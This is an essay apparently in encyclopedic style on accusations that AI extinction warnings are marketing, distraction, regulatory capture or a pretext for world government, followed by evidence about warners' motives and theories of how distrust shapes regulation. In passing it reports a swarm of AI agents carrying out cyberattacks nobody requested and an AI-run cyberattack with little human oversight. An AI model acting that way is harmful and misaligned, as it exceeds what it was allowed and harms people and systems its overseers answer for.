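# Distrust of AI risk warnings and the prospects for AI safety regulation

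## The accusation that AI risk warnings are a scheme

Warnings of catastrophic AI risk are claims that advanced artificial intelligence could kill vast numbers of people, or end humanity, through misuse or because its makers lose control of it. Two public letters brought these warnings to a wide audience in 2023. In March, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a moratorium on more powerful systems. A later one-sentence letter, signed by the heads of the major AI companies, listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warnings gained new force in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten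 years above 10 percent.

People who give such warnings often ask for safety regulation, meaning laws that would require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to test their systems, report on them or hold them back. Many people respond with an accusation that has little to do with the technology. They say the warnings are a scheme to sell products, draw attention away from present harms, shut out competitors or seize control. Coxon expected this accusation and wrote in his resignation thread, "This is not a marketing stunt."

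The accusation may affect the prospects for regulation whether or not it is true. Its effect depends on which version people believe, because there are at least five versions and their believers want different laws.

### Five versions

The mildest version of the accusation is that danger makes good advertising. Serazio (2026) made this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings. On this argument, companies with such valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and warning that AI could cause extinction makes it sound that powerful. The warnings also imply that AI can handle routine office work such as email.

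The accusation predates the listings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that OpenAI had no reason to worry about frightening its customers because it was selling fearsome power. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour applied the word to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Jones (2026) applied it to the British campaign Pull the Plug in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Rivals in the industry make the accusation too. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* covers a podcast in which OpenAI's chief executive made it about Anthropic's promotion of a model that supposedly outperformed humans at getting past security measures.

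Other critics object that talk of doom draws attention away from present problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on 14 September, declined to guess whether the executives believed their own warnings. She argued that the warnings came at a convenient time, just as people of different politics were uniting against data centers and AI in classrooms, and that talking about extinction let executives avoid both subjects. An earlier Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put much of the blame on the press. In his view,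 its obsession with killer software hides the deadlier fact that America's public-interest regulators no longer function.

Another version of the accusation is that AI companies seek regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. According to this argument, frightened legislators write demanding rules that large companies can afford to follow, but small companies and the makers of open models, which anyone may download and run, cannot. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also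 held Anthropic principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the charge a convenient line for accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

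Others made the same accusation as Sacks. In November 2025 Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said an AI system had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Murphy had let himself be "played by people who want regulatory capture" (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). LeCun worried that the resulting rules would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The following September, left-wing outlets ran the same accusation. Stoller (2026) wrote in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic was weeks away from a listing that would value it in the trillions.

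By November 2025, Sacks had widened his target from one company to a whole movement. He wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic but had been manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with donations from effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and some of them put preventing extinction ahead of more immediate causes. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks was drawing on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

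Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. This is weak evidence because the two countries differ in many ways besides American philanthropists' spending. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor by Weiss-Blatt's count, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the better objection that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires talk about. If the donors had manufactured American opinion, the public would probably share their fears.

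The most sweeping version of the accusation is that the warnings are a pretext for world government. The New American, a magazine whose parent organisation is the John Birch Society, raised this as a question in two articles within a week in September 2026. Kyrylenko (2026), in *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, asked whether the scare was a "New Globalist Push". Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm, or a Scheme for Control?*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control.

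An essay from the year before, Dragu's (2025) *AI: The Globalists' Tool for World Government*, makes the reasoning clearer. It quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who thinks that "one-world governance" is most people's default answer to any existential risk, and who wonders whether policing every computer on earth would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Thiel's argument doesn't require a plot, since frightened people could sincerely ask for a world government, but Dragu alleges one. He writes that international bodies have used climate change and nuclear war as excuses for decades, and that the United Nations will almost certainly propose to control people's keyboards as well. Official American policy also opposes global control, but without alleging a plot. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology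 office, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI".

### What the accusers want

Both the left and the right make the accusation, and they use similar vocabulary. Sacks uses "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the groups that want AI regulated, while Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, attacks a "Chatbot Industrial Complex", meaning the companies that sell AI. People on each side also disagree with one another. On the same September day that Lennard's article appeared, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urged readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The news site Zeteo ran an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares on why the threat is real, and a day later published *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), which argues that such stories mainly impress investors.

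The policies differ more than the rhetoric. Sacks has long favoured leaving the industry alone. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, he told them to slow down by themselves. By then he had left the post of AI czar and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks opposed giving them an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", or an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products do. So even Sacks accepts one kind of legal discipline, provided that it comes after the harm and gives no official the power to delay a release. Europe also uses product liability, and from 9 December 2026 it applies strict liability to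 standalone software, in addition to the regulation that Sacks rejects.

Stoller starts from much the same suspicion but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He fears that the people building AI will decide how government treats them, and he wants government to govern them without their help. Lennard wants attention on data centers and the use of AI in war. Bode wants effective regulators. Dragu fears world government but still tells citizens to rein in AI where it threatens their privacy.

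A legislator who hears from constituents that AI risk warnings are a scheme therefore learns very little about how they want her to vote. A survey that counts people who call the warnings hype is similarly uninformative unless it also includes a question about what they want done.

### Conspiracy framing and warranted suspicion

Some of these accusations allege a plot, while others express ordinary doubt about someone with a stake in the issue. Conspiracy framing means presenting a risk warning as part of a hidden, coordinated and self-serving plan, whether or not the accuser offers evidence. Warranted suspicion means doubt about someone who gives a warning that is based on their documented interests or conduct and would change with the evidence.

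*Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, a column by Strom (2026) on the conservative site Hot Air, is a clear case of conspiracy framing. It describes the warnings as an attempt by the AI companies to build a cartel that becomes "too big to fail". Strom says Democrats go along because, in exchange for rescuing the companies, they will get to decide what AI presents as reality. He calls the whole thing a "PsyOp" and likens it to "the COVID playbook". In his account, the plan is concealed, several parties coordinate it, and all of them profit. Sacks expressed the same idea when he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Strom does grant that AI is dangerous in other ways, so a person can use conspiracy framing and still want something done about AI.

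Serazio is a fair example of warranted suspicion. He points to listings that anyone can check, allows that the risks may be real, and says that the warnings help the sale "intentional or not". But if a warning counts as advertising whatever the speaker intended, proof of sincerity cannot count against the charge. Evidence about sales and investment still could. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings. A few days of trading settle nothing, but such evidence should influence anyone whose suspicion is warranted.

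Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, moves between alleging a conspiracy and making an argument about incentives. He begins with a real conspiracy from December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He then argues that AI executives have found a better trick, which is to talk up future dangers so that present ones look small. His evidence is circumstantial but has some weight. Executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it, and they made the call while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that threatened their profits. He writes that the chief executives perhaps agreed on this strategy in "a secret meeting on a spring day in 2023", but then says it is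 more likely that each saw the power of the story and pushed ahead.

The cigarette case also shows that calling a charge "conspiracy framing" does not settle whether it is true, since an accurate description of the Plaza meeting in 1954 would have fit that label. Sacks's November charge has the same form. The funding evidence for it shows that many groups share a few donors, but not that the groups coordinate, let alone that they created the public's distrust.

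### Trust, and the four stages of feasibility

People can distrust government, AI companies, or both. Political trust is confidence that government will act competently and in the public interest. Corporate trust is confidence that companies will act safely and honestly. Regulation is an obvious remedy for someone who trusts government but not AI companies. Bode, who thinks little of either the companies or the regulators, has a harder time finding a remedy.

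The accusation fits well with populism, the view that politics is a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite, because the people giving the warnings are mostly executives, scientists and rich donors. Stoller alludes to technocracy (rule by technical experts, or deference to them) when he describes effective altruists as believers in a cadre of "hyper-rational elites" who can guide humanity. The charge of technocracy matters especially for safety rules because many of them would rely on specialists to judge whether a model is dangerous. Constantin notes that Sacks has already questioned the independence of one such group, the evaluator METR.

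Feasibility is the chance that a rule gets through four stages, and distrust may affect each one differently. At the first stage, public support, people who think AI companies are dishonest may well want them regulated more tightly, while people who think the danger is invented may see no need for regulation.

The next stage is priority and enactment. Many popular rules never become law because no legislator spends scarce time on them. LeCun intervened at this stage when he told Murphy, a senator who was already calling for regulation, that Murphy's reason for acting was a trick.

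Compliance is whether developers obey the rule once it exists. A company that thinks a rival is using a safety law against it may do the least it can get away with. But a suspicious public may give journalists and employees more reason to expose a company that breaks the rule.

A rule is durable if it survives later attempts to repeal it, overturn it in court, gradually weaken it or pre-empt it. Pre-emption is when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Sacks's complaint about a state regulatory frenzy is relevant here because anyone who believes that one company frightened the states into legislating can use that as an argument for pre-emption. A rule can also lose its early support. Many people who are angry at AI companies might back a law, then abandon it when they learn that those companies helped to write it.

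## What the record shows about the motives behind the warnings

People who warn about AI have left more than a decade of interviews, emails, grants and job changes, so some versions of the accusation against them are fairly easy to check. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called it "clearly false" that the warnings are a ploy for hype, distraction or regulatory capture. He isn't neutral, since he co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites as evidence, but he relies mostly on public records. He argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb".

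### Experts with nothing to sell

Alexander's main figures come from Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. About 72 percent thought safety research deserved higher priority.

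Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public about AI in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do it. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Hinton's and Kokotajlo's decisions to leave suggest that they weren't trying to profit from AI.

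A larger survey found that extinction was the main worry of few AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses that they collected in June and July 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or hype (5 percent). Most respondents (87 percent) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

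O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey in Grace's series for asking researchers the probability of extinction, which they say treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge and hides how uncertain they are. That is a reasonable objection to taking the 10 percent literally. Still, the two sets of answers are compatible, because a researcher can believe in a one-in-ten chance of extinction and worry more about what criminals will do with AI next year. The categories also affect the comparison, since O'Donovan's team counted worries about alignment and control (4 percent) separately from existential risk, and some malicious uses could be catastrophic. Their response rate was only 7.6 percent, so the sample may not represent the field. Both surveys predate the events that prompted the warnings of 2026.

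Many researchers with no stake in the AI companies therefore take extinction seriously, though few rank it first. Alexander goes further, writing that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, but he does not properly compare the two groups. His list of people also does little to answer Sacks's charge against donors and activists, since Kokotajlo left his company to start a nonprofit.

### Old beliefs and new incentives

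The history of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies made up the danger. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013, in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in tech at the time. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he focused mainly on safety and hoped to get rival organisations to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of AI labs that might eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Amodei's public proposal of September 2026 is recognisably the same idea, so he can't have invented it for a stock-market listing.

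The same episode includes evidence of commercial motives. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money and win. Sam Altman's record is odder, because he talked less about doom once he had more to sell. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. That change may well have been convenient, but it is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

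Other executives did very well out of AI without warning that it was dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, dismissed a New Yorker writer's worries in 2023 by comparing the technology to a microwave oven. Their success supports the claim that warning of danger would be a poor way to sell AI. An executive can sell it by promising that it will be wonderful, without giving legislators a reason to inspect it.

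Anthropic is different because caution is part of what it sells. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts talent and its rivals copy it. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. The strategy works best if safety is profitable, so Amodei expects sincere belief and commercial advantage to coincide. Proof of either is therefore not evidence against the other.

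An academic version of the advertising argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" to mean promises of civilisational change so distant that nobody can check them, which keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. His paper is theoretical and does not test whether extinction warnings have raised any money.

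The documents are enough to reject the claim that executives invented the danger, whether to take a company public or to derail a European law. They don't settle how sincere people use their fears, including when they speak up, which rules they ask for, and whether they expect to write those rules themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to an industry that polices itself, especially when the person proposing the plan runs the company that is winning the race, is about to go public and boasts of a $30 trillion market.

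### Who influences the rules

An accusation of regulatory capture is a claim about laws, so evidence about what executives believe can't prove or refute it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture to exclude failed lobbying and lobbying that happens to produce a good law.

The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that the industry influenced policy through agenda-setting, or shaping which issues policymakers think about. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, information management in nine, and the industry's prestige and its influence over the media in seven each. These counts don't measure how much influence passed through each channel.

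Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American policy, but most feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, the opposite of what Sacks and LeCun warn about. The experts' examples included exemptions for particular companies and attempts to move legal duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models. In Europe, companies had tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open models and to raise the threshold of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, citing LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. Such accusations can themselves be a way for a company to lobby against a safety law.

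The rules that AI executives have requested don't all fit one theory of their motives. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, which critics saw as a way to protect OpenAI from competitors. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". In November 2026 Amodei opposed broad pre-emption of state laws and wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted a comfortable federal regime would normally ask for both pre-emption and protection from liability. But Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which for the leading company means keeping its lead.

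Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* provides the most detailed evidence of an organised effort. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and the first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. Chuck Schumer was then the Senate majority leader, and each of his three lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

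The funder also had close ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its four-person board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Jeff Alstott worked at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. He emailed a licensing proposal to several members of another policy network, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's explanation was that the document was not final. (Wei, the lead author of the study of capture, was also a fellow at RAND.)

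Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest, and it is hard to disagree, because a fellow paid by a foundation with strong views on AI policy should not be drafting that policy. Horizon's director replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that it valued "ideological diversity". The money, the access and some of the secrecy are well documented, but there is much less evidence that anyone used them to enrich an AI company. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and the Senate offices that replied said that senators or their senior staff controlled the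 policy.

Politico's reporting supports part of Sacks's accusation. A few donors did pay for a campaign about catastrophic risk, but it was meant to persuade officials in Washington, not the public.

### The distraction argument

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms seldom spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and opinion pieces. In slightly simplified form it runs:

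1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate the debate about AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
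3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Uuk's position at the Future of Life Institute is relevant because the institute published the March 2023 call for a moratorium.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors, and the resulting rush to build AI frightened people. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

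One reply to the concern about the dominance of executives is that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the one-sentence letter about extinction. This reply is less convincing, because a long list of signatories doesn't show who gets meetings with ministers, and the interviews about capture suggest that the industry's prestige gives it an advantage in getting them.

Kayser-Bril has some evidence for the other two effects. He notes that official lists of AI risks from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not include societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction letter, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but the technology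 had also changed, and a politician who had just seen ChatGPT had her own reasons to think about what might come next.

The second premise depends on whether attention is scarce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that people in Washington felt they would get "one shot" at technology before Congress stopped paying attention. If he is right, a bill about future catastrophes could easily displace one about biased software. Analysts can study both at once, as RAND's spokesman said, but the Senate may not be able to take up both. Experiments on ordinary readers can't settle how a legislature divides its time. The argument is therefore plausible for Congress but unproven in general, and it doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere.

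### What the warnings of 2026 cost

Warnings are easy to make, so a suspicious person might reasonably ask what the people making them have sacrificed. By the summer of 2026 those people included many ordinary employees. In July, 1,386 staff of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signing it probably required little sacrifice, but its reasoning explains how someone can fear a technology and keep building it.

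Coxon's resignation in September cost him more money. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". The post had 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Alexander says that Coxon "likely" gave up millions of dollars in equity. The figure could be lower, since departing employees usually keep shares they have already earned. Even so, he left about ten weeks before Anthropic went public and accused it of "gambling with our lives", which is hard to explain as marketing. His sacrifice is good evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence of what the executives who stayed believe.

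Amodei published his first essay on slowing down a few days later, on 12 September. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had warned against "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. Amodei gave two reasons for now wanting a slower pace, both of which outsiders can investigate. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face.

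His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Letting in evaluators who may report bad news has a downside for a company, but it did not slow anything down. The other steps would also bind competitors.

Stoller had published his attack the day before. He pointed out that Anthropic's listing would make many worried employees rich, and that the AI companies were probably unprofitable and faced cheaper Chinese rivals. The timing looks convenient for Anthropic, but less so for OpenAI, because Altman said on 12 September that it would be "ill-advised" for his company to go public just then. Anthropic went public in November. The following week Wilcox (2026) repeated the capture accusation for a conservative audience in *Claude's cultish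 creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*.

On 30 November Amodei announced measures closer to a sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and its protection against theft. The company had also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had paused some model launches, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

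The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, was less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the group's model the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

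The estimate of "2 to 3 days" measures how much time the world gains, not how much Anthropic sacrifices. Anthropic's sacrifice is whatever it loses in sales, staff time and lead over its rivals, and a six-week delay could hurt the company a lot while doing very little for anyone's safety. Such a delay could still be a costly signal, an act that would be a serious sacrifice for someone who did not believe the claim, because a costly signal only has to hurt the sender.

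It is hard to tell how much the six-week pause in pretraining hurt Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. People outside the company can't compare the delay with the schedule it would otherwise have kept, although evaluators with good enough access might be able to.

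Some of the harshest critics of Amodei's plan were people who fear AI. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises Häggström's earlier comparison of the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed 50 to 85. Investors took the news well. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading, having dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news, but shareholders do not seem to have thought the delay would cost them much.

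## How distrust could help or block regulation, in theory

Many voters will go on doubting the people who warn about AI, and scholars disagree about how such doubt affects regulation. Four economists argue that people who distrust business demand more regulation, even from a government they think is corrupt. Several American political scientists argue that people who distrust government turn against policies that require them to give something up. Distrust of companies could therefore increase support for AI safety rules while distrust of government reduces it, and the same voter may distrust both.

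### Distrust of business as a reason to regulate

Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), set out to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government. Their model has three steps:

1. Each person grows up "civic" or "uncivic" and can then start a business. The business earns its owner an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the owner is uncivic, it also does harm of size e to the community, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. The model assumes that e is greater than 1.
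2. People vote either to leave business alone or to make every owner get permission from an official.
3. Officials come from the same population. Civic officials refuse everyone, because they can't tell good owners from bad ones. Uncivic officials sell permission, and the bribe that earns them the most is 1/2. Only uncivic owners pay it, and only those whose business will earn more than that.

Let α be the share of people who are civic. Leaving out a tiny productivity bonus that the model gives civic owners, the net output of business is:

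- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)e
- with regulation: (1 − α)²(3/4 − e)/2

The square is there because a regulated business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official.

Suppose that e is 1.5 and nobody is civic. Without regulation, everyone opens a business and net output is −1. With regulation, every official is corrupt, but the bribe keeps out the less profitable half of the businesses, and the loss shrinks to −0.375. Voters therefore prefer regulation even when they know that officials are corrupt. Aghion and colleagues summarize this view as "Government is bad, but business is worse." With this much harm, regulation is the better choice as long as fewer than about 63 percent of people are civic.

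Aghion and colleagues compared 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps it takes to open a business legally. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation. The correlation held after adjusting for income, education and population, but not among poor countries. Some of the exceptions were former communist countries, which had little regulation despite high distrust.

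Individual answers are more direct evidence. People with no confidence in major companies scored slightly higher, by about 0.2 points, on a ten-point scale of wanting government to take more responsibility. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If distrust of officials put people off government action, this second group should have scored clearly lower. In the former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were even slightly more likely to prefer a planned economy.

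These are correlations, and a permit to open a shop is very different from a safety test for an AI system. In the model, distrust raises the demand for regulation only because voters expect dishonest businesses to do harm. In the arithmetic above, no regulation is better than regulation once e falls below 1/4, even if everyone is dishonest. Someone who thinks that AI companies invented the danger of extinction is in effect setting e close to zero for that danger, however much she distrusts the companies. She may want strict rules on data centers or chatbots for children but see no point in a law against catastrophe. Distrust of companies should therefore help most with rules about harms that people already believe in.

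### Distrust of government as a reason to refuse

In *Why Trust Matters*, Hetherington (2006) asks why American policy has become much more conservative since the 1960s when the public has not. He argues that people lost faith in the federal government, which would have had to carry out the programmes they might otherwise have supported.

On this theory, trust is a shortcut that people use to judge whether a policy will turn out well. Rudolph and Evans (2005), in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, argue that people rely on it when a policy requires them to sacrifice their money or their principles. They found that trust affected support for spending more among conservatives than among liberals, because supporting it required conservatives to sacrifice more of their principles. According to *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts*,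 the pattern was reversed for tax cuts, where trust increased support only among liberals.

In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and Rudolph said that health care reform and the economic stimulus under Obama both started out very popular, but low trust had eroded that support by the time Congress voted. They added that trust depends heavily on who is president. In 2010 more than half of Republicans said they never trusted the government in Washington, although Republicans often trust it a lot when a Republican is in charge. An AI safety agency could therefore lose half its supporters after an election even if its work stayed the same. It is more encouraging for such an agency that people trusted particular departments, even politicised ones like the Environmental Protection Agency, much more than "the government in Washington".

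Observational studies suggest that distrust causes the opposition. *Trust in Government and the American Public's Responsiveness to Rising Inequality* used American surveys from 1984 to 2016 and concluded that because people did not trust the federal government to carry out redistribution, they did not demand it in response to growing inequality. But Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, ran three survey experiments that used information about political corruption to raise people's trust substantially. Support for redistribution barely changed, and the effects were about as small as in two placebo experiments.

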